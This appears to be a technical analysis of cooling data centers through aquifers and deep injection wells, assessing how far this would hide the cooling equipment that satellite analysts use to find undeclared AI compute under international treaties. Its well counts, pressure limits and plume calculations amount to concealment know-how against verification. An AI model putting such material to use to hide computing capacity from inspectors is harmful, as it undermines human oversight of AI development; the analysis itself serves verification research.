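# Putting Data-Center Waste Heat into Aquifers and Deep Wells: Capacity, Spread and Detectability

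## Why cooling equipment matters to AI verification, and how heat can be put underground

A data center runs its computers day and night, and nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat. The chips stop working if that heat stays inside, so most operators release it to the outside air through fans and cooling towers. Groundwater can also carry the heat away. A pump lifts cool water from a well, the water absorbs the heat, and a second well returns it to the ground some degrees warmer. Operators can have ordinary reasons for wanting this. Project InnerSpace, an organisation that promotes geothermal energy, describes aquifers (the water-bearing layers that feed wells) as a stable place for large data centers to sink heat, or as a thermal store that helps lower their demand at peak load.

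The idea also matters for international agreements about AI. Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit the most powerful AI systems by controlling the hardware behind them. A state or company that meant to break such a treaty would want an undeclared data center, one that it was required to report but did not. Analysts who look for data centers in satellite images rely heavily on cooling equipment. If the heat went into an aquifer or a deep well, much of that equipment could disappear from view. Whether this would hide a data center depends on how much heat the ground can absorb and what traces the heat leaves there.

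### Why anyone has to search for buildings

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name unauthorised training of AI models and unauthorised data centers as two violations a verifier would have to catch. Inspectors can watch chips only in buildings they know about, so a hidden building defeats most of the other checks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the work into keeping new chips under control, stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, and finding undeclared capacity. They are fairly hopeful about the first two, because few factories make advanced AI chips and an inspector who distrusts a known site can have its power cut as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as violations come to need less computing.

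Better chips could in principle make it unnecessary to search for undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) discusses processors that would refuse to run forbidden work, so an undeclared cluster would be useless for it. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would hold against a capable attacker, and they warn that fixing this might require replacing millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think hunting for rogue data centers would be difficult and recommend tracking the chips instead.

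Chips are easiest to track before they leave the factory, so those sold before a treaty takes effect are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. They expect that further work would trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

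### What an analyst sees from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds and measures large AI data centers for a public database. The group distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise the cooling equipment. Cooling towers appear as rectangular blocks topped with large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers, with grids of small fans that show up clearly only in images finer than 30 centimetres per pixel. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of sight.

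Analysts also use cooling equipment to estimate a site's size. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, measures the fans and the floor space, and converts the result into megawatts. On one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. If a site sent its heat underground, analysts would therefore lose this way of estimating its size as well as a marker for finding it.

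The generators and the substation would still be there, and so would the power demand, unless the operator did without the grid. Data centers without visible cooling already exist. Epoch AI notes that the standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Its researchers found a group of these buildings in Mississippi anyway, after a newspaper had mentioned the county and they recognised the shape. That is encouraging for a verifier, though the method needed both a tip and a standard building. Public data are far from complete even for sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the gap reflects its focus on large, recent and mostly American sites.

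### The 10 MW line

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower size limit for detecting data centers by satellite at about 10 MW of electrical power. They equate this with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each being the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Above that size, they conclude, an analyst can find most facilities whose operators make no effort to hide them.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a single program, written by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the number comes from one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

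They add a physical argument, which seems to me the sturdier of the two props.

Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers pay for themselves only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW computing hall can fit on about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. This argument assumes that the heat leaves through equipment in the open air, which is not true of groundwater cooling.

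The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about satellites. Its guide covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the Federation warns that even these may look too generic to identify without prior knowledge of the location. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" for now. The two assessments are compatible, because a program that recognises every large data center in a sample can still be a poor tool for searching a whole country. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across millions of buildings.

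All of this concerns sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, under active concealment, a verifier cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe concealment as under-investigated.

This range gives two reference cases. The smaller is 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 kW per chip. The larger is 150 to 200 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1.5 to 2 kW per chip. It comes from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, in which Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 MW on their own and about 150 MW with their servers and network switches. They give 200 MW as a plausible high end for denser hardware. The larger case therefore uses 15 to 20 times the power for ten times the computing,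 because the two estimates include different things. At the higher per-chip figures, 10,000 chips would need 15 to 20 MW, so 10 MW is best read as a low figure for a site of that size.

### Water as a hiding place for heat

Wasil and colleagues were optimistic about infrared images because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask, though thermal images have limits. But their list of evasion techniques includes putting the data center underground and concealing its cooling, for example by "pumping heat into a large body of water", an example they do not develop.

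Teague and colleagues analyse underwater data centers, which are easy to cool but hard to maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and many common faults need a technician to unplug a part or clean a connector. Teague and colleagues therefore judge underwater sites a less likely evasion route than mines, excavated cavities or disguised industrial buildings, where staff can walk in. They do not analyse what would happen if one of these land sites put its heat into the ground.

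They also calculate how fast a sea current 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep must move to absorb 200 MW and stay within 0.3°C of its normal temperature, which is about the natural variation in the calmer ocean basins. The answer is 0.17 metres per second. Most open coasts have faster currents than that, so dilution hides the heat. Groundwater also carries heat away, but much more slowly.

A limited search found no verification study that treats aquifers as a heat sink, though one may exist. For now, judgments about groundwater have to draw on hydrogeology, the study of groundwater, and on the work of engineers who have put warm or cold water into the ground for other purposes.

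### How water sits and moves in rock

An aquifer is a layer of rock or sediment that holds water and lets it flow to wells and springs. Except in caves, the water fills the gaps between grains of sand and gravel, or the cracks in harder rock. Porosity is the share of the volume that these gaps take up, often a quarter to a third in sand. Permeability is how easily water flows through them, which depends on how wide they are and how well they connect. Clay can have a higher porosity than sand and still let almost no water through, because its gaps are microscopic.

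A bed of clay or shale can therefore serve as a confining layer, which water crosses only very slowly. An aquifer without such a layer above it is unconfined, and added water raises the water table around the injection well. Under a confining layer, the added water raises the pressure instead, and this increase can travel much farther and faster than the water does. The confining layer also keeps warm water from rising directly to the surface, although heat can still pass through it by conduction.

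In 1856 the French engineer Henry Darcy published experiments on water flowing through sand, and hydrogeologists still use his result:

q = K × i

Here i is the hydraulic gradient, the drop in water level per metre of distance. K is the hydraulic conductivity, which combines the permeability of the rock with the density and viscosity of the water. The product q is the Darcy flux, the volume of groundwater that crosses a unit area of aquifer per unit time. In a productive gravel with a K of 50 metres per day and a water level that falls 2 metres per kilometre, the flux is 50 × 0.002, or 0.1 cubic metres per square metre per day. A section of this aquifer 100 metres wide and 20 metres thick carries 200 cubic metres a day.

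The water moves faster than the flux because it can only flow through the pores. With a porosity of 0.25, its average speed is 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4 metres per day, about 150 metres a year. The sea current in Teague and colleagues' estimate covers 0.4 metres in less than three seconds. Heat put into an aquifer stays nearby for a long time, which helps to hide it but also limits how much the aquifer can take.

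### Four ways to arrange the wells

Open-loop groundwater cooling is the simplest arrangement. A pump in the extraction well lifts water at its natural temperature, which in shallow aquifers stays near the yearly average air temperature at the surface. The water runs through a heat exchanger, typically a stack of thin metal plates that transfer heat from the building's coolant to the groundwater without letting the two liquids mix. An injection well then returns the warmed water to the same aquifer. The two wells form a doublet. The aquifer gains all the heat with no net loss of water. A body of warmed groundwater, the thermal plume, spreads from the injection well while the computers run. The plume's arrival at the extraction well, called thermal breakthrough, weakens the cooling.

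Aquifer thermal energy storage (ATES) uses similar wells but reverses the flow with the seasons. In summer the operator pumps water from a cold zone, uses it to cool the building and injects the warmed water into a separate warm zone. In winter the operator pumps water from the warm zone, removes its heat and returns it to the cold zone. The heat goes either to buildings that need it or to the cold outside air through a dry cooler, a fan-driven radiator that evaporates no water. Reservoir thermal energy storage (RTES) applies the same idea to deeper formations, where the water is usually brackish or saline.

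In a balanced system of this kind, the ground stores heat for some months before the operator extracts it. This suits an office block, which needs cooling in summer and heating in winter. A data center produces heat all year, so in winter its operator must get rid of both the current heat and the stored heat. That requires either a large customer for the heat or outdoor fans, and an analyst would be looking for the fans.

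A deep injection well puts fluid into a formation below usable groundwater, normally with confining layers in between. Steel casing and cement seal the well off from the shallower rock. Industry uses such wells mainly for liquid waste and the salty water that comes up with oil and gas. They can also be used for one-way cooling, in which water from elsewhere takes up the heat and is injected permanently. The operator then needs a constant supply of new water, and the pressure in the formation rises unless fluid leaves it elsewhere.

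Rock commonly warms by 25 to 30°C per kilometre of depth, so a formation one or two kilometres down may already be as warm as the water from a data center, or warmer. A one-way well still disposes of the heat, because the injected water carries it down. But a loop that drew its cooling water from the same depth would provide little or no cooling.

Geothermal reinjection provides good evidence of how much water a deep formation can accept and how the pressure affects it, because geothermal operators move very large volumes of water through deep wells for decades. It does not test whether the same formation could absorb a data center's heat, because geothermal operators remove heat from the ground. Hot water or steam comes up from the reservoir, a power station or heating network takes the heat out, and the operator returns the cooled water to keep up the pressure and replace the fluid. Over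 the years, the rock around the injection wells usually gets colder.

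## How many megawatts an aquifer can accept: the heat and water balance

The number of megawatts an aquifer can accept depends on its wells, how long the site runs, and the natural groundwater flow. The wells limit how fast warm water can enter the ground. The rock and the water in it can store only so much heat, so a site that runs for ten years needs a far larger volume of aquifer than one that runs for a year. Natural groundwater flow carries some heat away, and a site that adds heat more slowly than the flow removes it could run indefinitely. Birdsell, Adams and Saar (2021), in *Minimum transmissivity and optimal well spacing and flow rate*, separate the first two limits for aquifers that store summer heat for winter. A data center operator who only wants to get rid of heat also has to consider the natural flow.

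### The flow of water

Each of these limits depends on how much water the site pumps:

Q = P ÷ (c × ΔT)

The required flow is Q = P ÷ (c × ΔT), where Q is in cubic metres per second, P is the heat in megawatts, and ΔT is how many degrees warmer the injected water is than the natural groundwater. The heat capacity c is the energy that warms one cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4.18 megajoules. With a rise of 10 degrees, each cubic metre takes up 41.8 megajoules. A 10 MW site produces 10 megajoules of heat every second, so it needs 10 ÷ 41.8, or 0.24 cubic metres per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about three hours. A 150 MW site needs 3.6 cubic metres per second, which would fill the pool in 12 minutes.

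Power stations already use larger flows of cooling water, though mostly from rivers, lakes and the sea. *Ground Water Use for Cooling* (Lippmann and Tsang, 1980) cites 900 million cubic metres a year for an average 1,000 MW steam power station. The 150 MW data center would pump 113 million, about an eighth of that.

Cooling towers need much less water because they evaporate it, and evaporating a litre absorbs nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10 degrees. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says conventional cooling towers consume about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or roughly 10,000 cubic metres. Groundwater cooling with a rise of 10 degrees circulates about 750,000 cubic metres per megawatt per year, about 75 times as much. A doublet returns all of this water to the aquifer, but a one-way system for 10 MW would need 7.5 million cubic metres of new water a year, about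 as much as 140,000 people use at home at 150 litres a day each.

### Wells and pumps

If each well can handle 50 litres a second, a 10 MW site needs five injection wells and five extraction wells, similar in scale to the water supply of a factory or a small town. A 150 MW site needs 72 of each, or 144 wells in total, and the pipes to connect them.

Fifty litres a second is a good flow for a well. *Design Considerations for High Temperature Storage in Dutch Aquifers* (Bakema, Pittens and colleagues, 2019) lists nine Dutch projects that stored water above 30°C. Their flows ranged from about 6 to 42 litres a second, although some of these figures may reflect what the buildings needed rather than what the aquifer could deliver.

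A builder also cannot be sure before drilling how many wells a site will need. At the Netherlands Institute of Ecology in Wageningen, the wells delivered less than half their design capacity, mainly because the sand was less permeable than expected. Bakema and colleagues conclude that the project should have begun with a test well. With the same shortfall, a 150 MW site would need more than 280 wells instead of 144.

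Pumping takes little electricity by comparison. The power is the weight of water lifted each second, multiplied by the height and divided by the efficiency of the pump:

pumping power = ρ × g × h × Q ÷ η

Here ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the lift and η is the efficiency. With a lift of 50 metres and an efficiency of 70%, the 150 MW site needs 1,000 × 9.81 × 50 × 3.6 ÷ 0.7 watts, which is about 2.5 MW, or 1.7% of the heat it removes.

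A deeper or less permeable formation needs more pumping power. Halloran, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Impact of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage for Data Center Cooling*, model underground cooling for a 1,000 MW data center and assume a total pressure drop of 10 bar, equivalent to a lift of about 100 metres, with pumps that are 80% efficient. On those assumptions, the pumps at the 150 MW site would need 4.5 MW, equal to 3% of the heat. Pumping power is unlikely to deter operators, since cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data center's electricity, according to NVIDIA.

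### What a well can inject

Injected water has to push the existing groundwater aside, which raises the pressure around the well. Birdsell and colleagues estimate the increase by applying Darcy's law to one injection well and one extraction well:

Δp = Q × μ ÷ (2π × k × b) × ln(L ÷ d)

Q is now the flow into one well, μ is the viscosity of the water, k is the permeability of the rock in square metres, and b is the thickness of the aquifer. Hydrogeologists call the product k × b the transmissivity. L is the distance between the two wells, and d is their diameter. Because the last term is a logarithm, the distance has little effect, and the result depends almost entirely on the flow and the transmissivity.

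Birdsell and colleagues give a typical permeability of 1 to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres and thickness of 20 to 50 metres for aquifers used in ordinary low-temperature storage. At the lower permeability and the greater thickness, with wells 500 metres apart and water at 20°C, injecting 50 litres a second raises the pressure by 1.2 bar, equivalent to raising the water level in the well by 12 metres. Most confined aquifers at a moderate depth could tolerate this increase.

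The upper limit on injection pressure is the point at which the water splits the rock or lifts the layers above it. *Analysis of Injection Capacity of Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage System* notes that too much pressure can open fractures near the well, letting water contaminate other layers or flood the surface. The most favourable case in Birdsell and colleagues' analysis is where the smallest stress in the ground equals the weight of the overlying rock. The safe pressure increase is then that weight minus the water pressure already present, or about 7 bar at a depth of 50 metres with their rock density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. In many places the smallest stress is horizontal and lower than this weight, so the rock splits at a lower pressure.

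A poor aquifer reaches this limit at a low flow rate. Birdsell and colleagues put the minimum transmissivity for low-temperature storage at around 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres. At that value, injecting 50 litres a second would need 60 bar, and at a depth of 50 metres each well could take only about 6 litres a second. A 150 MW site would then need nearly 600 injection wells.

Deeper rock can withstand more pressure, but it may be much less permeable. The main example in Birdsell and colleagues' study is a formation 575 metres down and 20 metres thick, with a permeability of 10⁻¹³ square metres. In the most favourable case, it could withstand about 85 bar. Injecting 50 litres a second would take 150 bar, so each well could inject at most about 28 litres a second before the rock began to fracture. In some deep formations, much smaller pressure changes can set off earthquakes.

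At large sites, the pressure increases from neighbouring wells also add up. A rough estimate can be made by treating the 72 injection wells of a 150 MW site as one well with a radius of 1 kilometre, with the centre of an equally large extraction field 3 kilometres away. In the aquifer where a single well raised the pressure by only 1.2 bar, the whole group would raise it by about 12 bar on average, which is more than the ground can withstand at a depth of 50 metres. At the upper end of the typical permeability range, the increase would be about 2.5 bar.

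The operator could reduce the pressure by alternating injection and extraction wells, so that each extraction well lowers the pressure at the injection wells beside it. But this puts warm wells next to cold ones, so the heat reaches the extraction wells sooner. A 10 MW site with five pairs of wells can largely avoid this trade-off in a good aquifer.

### What the rock can store

Once in the aquifer, the water shares its heat with the grains around it. In *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs*, Winick, Kitz and Adams (2025) calculate that a cubic metre of water-filled rock with a porosity of 20% holds about 3.0 megajoules per degree, 72% of it in the rock. Lippmann and Tsang assume a lower heat capacity for the rock, which gives 2.5 megajoules at the same porosity. The calculations below use this lower value.

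A 150 MW site releases 4.7 × 10¹⁵ joules in a year. Warming one square metre of a 50-metre-thick aquifer by 10 degrees takes 1,250 megajoules (2.5 × 50 × 10). One year of operation therefore warms 3.8 square kilometres through the full thickness, or 3.2 square kilometres with Winick and colleagues' value. A 10 MW site warms about 0.25 square kilometres a year, a circle with a radius of 280 metres.

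Each square kilometre of this aquifer can absorb 40 MW for one year, or 4 MW for ten years. A formation's capacity in megawatts therefore means little without a duration.

Ten years at 150 MW would warm 38 square kilometres if all the heat stayed in the aquifer. At ordinary rates of conduction, the layers above and below could take up perhaps a third of the heat over that time, so the warmed area would be closer to 25 square kilometres. A thicker aquifer also reduces the area in proportion. Even so, a 150 MW site would need several square kilometres of aquifer for each year or two of operation.

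Removing the stored heat every winter would stop the warm area from growing, but the heat would then have to go to a customer or be released outdoors with fans, as in any seasonal storage. In a 100 MW example from Winick and colleagues, the operator chills the rock in spring, uses the stored cold during the summer peak and releases the heat through a dry cooler.

### What natural flow can carry away

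Over a long enough period, the heat that an aquifer can accept without continued warming near the site equals the heat that passing groundwater removes. For each kilometre of aquifer measured across the direction of flow, this is:

heat carried away = q × b × 1,000 m × c × ΔT

The Darcy flux q was 0.1 metres a day in the earlier example of a productive gravel. If the gravel is 50 metres thick, 5,000 cubic metres of water flow through each kilometre of its width every day. That water carries away 2.4 MW if it is warmed by 10 degrees.

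This is very little for a data center. A 10 MW site would have to spread its heat across a 4.1-kilometre width of the aquifer, and a 150 MW site across 62 kilometres. A site that pumped groundwater without returning it would take the entire natural flow across the same width for its size.

Water in most aquifers moves more slowly than in this gravel, where it travels about 150 metres a year. Bloemendal and Olsthoorn, of Delft University of Technology, treat speeds above 25 metres a year as high for aquifer thermal energy storage. If the 25-metre figure is the speed of the water in the pores and the porosity is 0.25, the flow carries away only 0.4 MW per kilometre of aquifer width. Lippmann and Tsang expect less than 10 metres a year in most confined porous aquifers, which would mean less than 0.2 MW per kilometre.

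In such an aquifer, nearly all of a 10 MW site's heat would build up around the wells. In most places, the limit is therefore how much heat the aquifer can store, which makes one-way groundwater cooling temporary at this scale. Where groundwater flows fast enough to prevent a build-up, it carries the heat downstream, where others may detect it.

### When the warm water comes back

The cooling weakens before the whole aquifer is warm, because the pumps draw the injected water toward the extraction well. Gringarten and Sauty (1975), in *A theoretical study of heat extraction from aquifers with uniform regional flow*, developed a mathematical model of this process. They had geothermal heating in mind, in which the injected water is colder than the aquifer, but the calculation works equally well for warm water. When there is no natural flow, the time until thermal breakthrough has a simple form,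 which Lippmann and Tsang also use:

t = π × b × D² × R ÷ (3 × Q)

Here D is the distance between the wells, b is the thickness of the aquifer and Q is the flow. R is the heat capacity of the water-filled rock divided by that of water. The equation includes R because the grains must warm up before the heat can move on. With Lippmann and Tsang's values, R is 0.6.

Lippmann and Tsang's example has a flow of 10,000 cubic metres a day, enough to remove about 5 MW at a temperature rise of 10 degrees. In an aquifer 50 metres thick, with wells 500 metres apart, the formula gives breakthrough after 2.15 years, and a computer version of Gringarten and Sauty's model gave 2.05 years. The time to breakthrough increases with the square of the distance between the wells, so doubling the distance to 1,000 metres extends it to 8.6 years. Lippmann and Tsang considered even this short for a power station with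 a design life of about 30 years.

A 10 MW site pumps 20,700 cubic metres a day. If one pair of wells 500 metres apart carried all of it, breakthrough would come after π × 50 × 500² × 0.6 ÷ (3 × 20,700) = 380 days. For breakthrough to take ten years, the wells would have to be 1,550 metres apart. A single pair could rarely carry so much water, but two compact groups of wells would give a similar result if the groups were far apart compared with their size. For 150 MW, the ten-year distance is 6 kilometres.

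Cooling can continue after breakthrough because at first only the water that took the shortest path arrives warm, while the rest is still travelling along wider curves. In the idealised geometry behind the formula, half of the arriving water is at the injection temperature after three times the breakthrough time. At the 10 MW site, that would take about three years. By then, the data center would be adding heat to water that already carried some from an earlier pass.

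Natural groundwater flow can speed up or delay breakthrough. In Lippmann and Tsang's 500-metre example, a flow of 100 metres a year from the injection well toward the extraction well shortens the time to breakthrough from 2.15 to 1.84 years, while the same flow in the opposite direction lengthens it to 2.60 years. Designers therefore usually put the injection well downstream. In *A Novel Coupled bES-FEM Formulation with SUPG stabilization for Thermo-Hydro-Mechanical Analysis* (2024), a simulation with the injection well downstream likewise had its earliest breakthrough when there was no natural flow.

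With the injection well downstream, groundwater flow prevents breakthrough altogether when the Darcy flux exceeds 2 × Q ÷ (π × b × D). In the gravel with a flux of 0.1 metres a day, a single 10 MW pair would meet this condition with its wells 2.6 kilometres apart along the direction of flow. A site with enough land above a fast aquifer could therefore run without ever warming its own supply. At a tenth of the flux, the required spacing would be 26 kilometres.

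These times assume a uniform aquifer, as does most research on the return of warm water (Di Dato and colleagues, 2021), but real aquifers have layers through which water moves faster. In the Wageningen well, the upper 43% of the screen (the slotted section that lets water in) supplied 90% of the flow. If water moved through a whole aquifer in those proportions, the warm front in the faster part would arrive in about half the calculated time. Heat loss into the slower layers would delay it somewhat, so the formula gives a reasonable first estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

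Neighbouring systems can also make warm water return sooner. Ferguson and Woodbury (2006), in *Observed thermal pollution and post-development simulations of low-temperature geothermal systems in Winnipeg*, found warm water returning in four closely spaced cooling systems and concluded that an aquifer can support only a limited density of such systems.

### Warmer coolant

The figures so far are for a temperature rise of 10 degrees. With a larger rise, each cubic metre carries away more heat, so the site needs less water. At 20 degrees, the 150 MW site needs 1.8 cubic metres a second and 36 injection wells. At 30 degrees, it needs 1.2 cubic metres a second and 24 wells, and its pumps use about 0.8 MW.

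Recent hardware makes such a rise possible. In June 2026, NVIDIA said that the servers of its Rubin generation can take in coolant at up to 45°C, which then leaves at roughly 55°C. The coolant is a mixture of water and propylene glycol in a closed loop, so the heat has to pass through heat exchangers to reach the groundwater, and the temperature drops at each one. Halloran and colleagues assume two exchangers with a drop of 5 degrees at each. With coolant at 55°C, the groundwater could then leave at up to 45°C. Groundwater that started at 10°C could therefore rise by 30 degrees, with a margin of up to 5 degrees.

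NVIDIA's figure is for fully liquid-cooled servers. Earlier liquid-cooled models still cooled some components with air, and many older servers use air for everything. An undeclared site that depended on chips sold before a treaty might therefore need cooler water. But an inspector could not rule out a large temperature rise because the chips were old, since an indoor chiller can move heat from cool water into warmer water. Winick and colleagues estimate that about 5 units of heat can be moved per unit of electricity under good conditions. At that efficiency, moving 10 MW from the servers would take 2 MW of electricity, and 12 MW of heat would go into the ground.

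Warm-liquid cooling also makes breakthrough less serious. With the same losses at the heat exchangers, Rubin servers could use groundwater at up to 35°C. If the water started at 10°C and warmed by 10 degrees on each pass, it could return at 20°C and then at 30°C and still cool the servers. The operator would use the same rock three times, but would need three times the flow of a single pass that warmed the water by 30 degrees.

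At 30 degrees, the total heat is the same, but a 150 MW site warms 1.3 square kilometres a year instead of 3.8, and warms that ground three times as much. A kilometre of the productive gravel carries away 7.3 MW instead of 2.4, still far less than the site's 150 MW. The 10 MW pair of wells lasts about three years before breakthrough instead of one. Warmer coolant also reduces the number of wells needed.

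Most experience with aquifers also involves cooler water. Bakema and colleagues report that over 99% of the more than 3,000 Dutch storage systems inject water at a seasonal average below 25°C. Among the few hotter systems, those that stored water below 50°C in coarse sand had no recorded problems with their main components but recovered little of the heat. Low recovery would not matter for a data center that only needed to get rid of heat. Water at 40°C is about half as viscous as water at 10°C, so it takes less pressure to inject, but heating can cause minerals to form and clog the wells.

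### Results for 1, 10 and 150 MW

The values in the table are for an aquifer 50 metres thick, wells that each handle 50 litres a second and a lift of 50 metres. The row on natural flow uses a Darcy flux of 0.1 metres a day. The last row leaves out natural flow and treats each set of wells as a single point. Each cell gives values for temperature rises of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, in that order.

| | 1 MW | 10 MW | 150 MW |
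|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (m³ per second) | 0.024 / 0.012 / 0.008 | 0.24 / 0.12 / 0.08 | 3.6 / 1.8 / 1.2 |
| Injection wells (with as many for extraction) | 1 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 3 / 2 | 72 / 36 / 24 |
| Pumping power | 17 / 8 / 6 kW | 170 / 84 / 56 kW | 2.5 / 1.3 / 0.8 MW |
| Area warmed by the full rise in one year (km²) | 0.025 / 0.013 / 0.008 | 0.25 / 0.13 / 0.08 | 3.8 / 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Width of aquifer whose natural flow removes all the heat (km) | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 4.1 / 2.1 / 1.4 | 62 / 31 / 21 |
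| Distance between injection and extraction for ten years without breakthrough (km) | 0.5 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 1.1 / 0.9 | 6.0 / 4.2 / 3.5 |

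## How warm groundwater spreads and how slowly its heat reaches the surface

Heat that does not return to the extraction well spreads outward from the injection well and drifts with the groundwater. In a productive gravel aquifer, the warm zone beneath a 10 MW site would be more than a kilometre long after five years. If the top of the aquifer were 50 metres down, hardly any of that heat would have reached the surface by then. Springs, rivers and leaking wells can bring the heat up much sooner. The ground would stay warm for decades after the computers stopped.

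### What moves the heat

Four quantities govern the temperature at any point in an aquifer: the heat already stored there, the heat that arrives by conduction, the heat that flowing water carries in or out, and the heat that a well adds:

c_m × ∂T/∂t = ∇·(λ∇T) − c × q·∇T + H

The left side is the rate at which a cubic metre of water-filled rock gains heat. T is its temperature, t is time, and c_m is its heat capacity, about 2.5 megajoules per degree. The first term on the right is conduction, which moves heat from warm to cool material even where the water is still. It depends on the thermal conductivity λ, typically around 2.5 watts per metre per degree. The second term is advection, the transport of heat by flowing water, where q is the Darcy flux and c is the heat capacity of water. H is the heat from the well.

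*An HPC-Based Hydrothermal Finite Element Simulator for Modeling Underground Response* (Sun, Soga and colleagues, 2021) solves essentially this equation for whole districts. In its test case, a well injected warm water for six months. The heat spread sideways through the aquifer faster than up or down, because it could enter the confining layers only by conduction.

Where advection dominates, the equation gives a simple speed for the warm front:

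front speed = q × c ÷ c_m

With the Darcy flux of 0.1 metres a day used earlier, the thermal front moves at 0.1 × 4.18 ÷ 2.5, or 0.167 metres a day, which is about 60 metres a year. The water travels 2.4 times as fast. The front lags because the grains have to warm up first, as with breakthrough, and hydrogeologists call this thermal retardation. The exact speed depends on the minerals. With the heat capacities in *Radial Heat Transport*, a worked example for the widely used groundwater simulator MODFLOW 6, the front would move 54 metres a year.

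The front also blurs because water takes winding paths between the grains, some quicker than others. Modellers usually treat this dispersion as extra conduction and describe it with a length, the dispersivity. *Analytical solutions for predicting thermal plumes of groundwater heat pump systems* (Pophillat, Attard and colleagues, 2020) uses values of 1 to 6.2 metres along the flow and a tenth of that across it. At the upper values, the sides of a plume would blur by about 50 metres over 1.2 kilometres. That matters a great deal for a household heat pump, whose plume may be only tens of metres wide, but much less for a data center.

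The layers above and below the aquifer take up some of the heat. Pophillat and colleagues simulated 120 days of injection into an aquifer 10 metres thick, and 26% to 35% of the heat ended up in those layers. The share was highest where groundwater flowed fastest, because a long, thin plume touches more of the neighbouring rock. Conduction times grow with the square of the thickness, so an aquifer 50 metres thick would take about 25 times as long, or about eight years, to lose a similar share.

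Warm water also tends to rise. Water at 20°C is about 0.15% lighter than water at 10°C, and the water level in the example gravel falls by 0.2% of the distance travelled, so the upward force is nearly as strong as the force driving the natural flow. Layered sediments resist vertical flow more than horizontal flow, often by a factor of ten. With that resistance, the warm front could rise by up to about 5 metres a year, so much of the heat may sit near the top of the aquifer after several years. The upward force on water at 40°C is about five times that on water at 20°C.

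### One plume after 5 and 20 years

At 60 metres a year, natural flow would carry the warm front 300 metres in five years and 1.2 kilometres in twenty. This is a good estimate for a small system, but a large one also pushes water outward from its injection wells. Directly downstream of a single injection point, the front moves at:

u × (1 + a ÷ x), where a = Q ÷ (2π × b × q)

Here u is the speed of the front under natural flow alone, x is the distance from the well, Q is the injected flow and b is the thickness of the aquifer. For a 10 MW site with a temperature rise of 10 degrees and an aquifer 50 metres thick, a is about 660 metres. Closer to the well than that, the injection moves the heat faster than the natural flow does. Adding up the movement over time gives these distances:

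| | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Natural flow alone | 300 m | 1.2 km |
| 1 MW site | 440 m | 1.4 km |
| 10 MW site | 850 m | 2.2 km |

Heat from the 10 MW site also spreads about 450 metres upstream in five years and 620 metres in twenty. It cannot spread beyond 660 metres, where the natural groundwater flow cancels the outward flow of injected water. The warm zone is a slightly stretched circle at first and only gradually becomes the long plume shown in textbooks. These figures ignore the pull of the extraction well and the heat lost to neighbouring layers, both of which would shorten the distances.

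Pophillat and colleagues also give a formula for a plume's greatest width, Q ÷ (b × q). For the 10 MW site, it gives 4.1 kilometres, the same as the earlier heat balance, but the plume would need much longer than 20 years to reach that width.

Heat can travel much faster in other gravels. In the fastest case that Pophillat and colleagues tested, a fine gravel with a steeper gradient, water moves at 10 metres a day. Heat would then travel 1.6 kilometres a year, or 8 kilometres in five years and 32 in twenty if the gravel extended that far. In a layer of this gravel 50 metres thick, a 10 MW plume would be only about 140 metres wide.

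A single region can contain much of this range. *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks for Groundwater Heat Plume Prediction* (Maheshwari, Pelzer and Schulte, 2026) uses permeabilities and gradients chosen to match boreholes around Munich. The highest and lowest values imply Darcy fluxes that differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. Predicting a plume requires local measurements, because a general figure for "gravel" could be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

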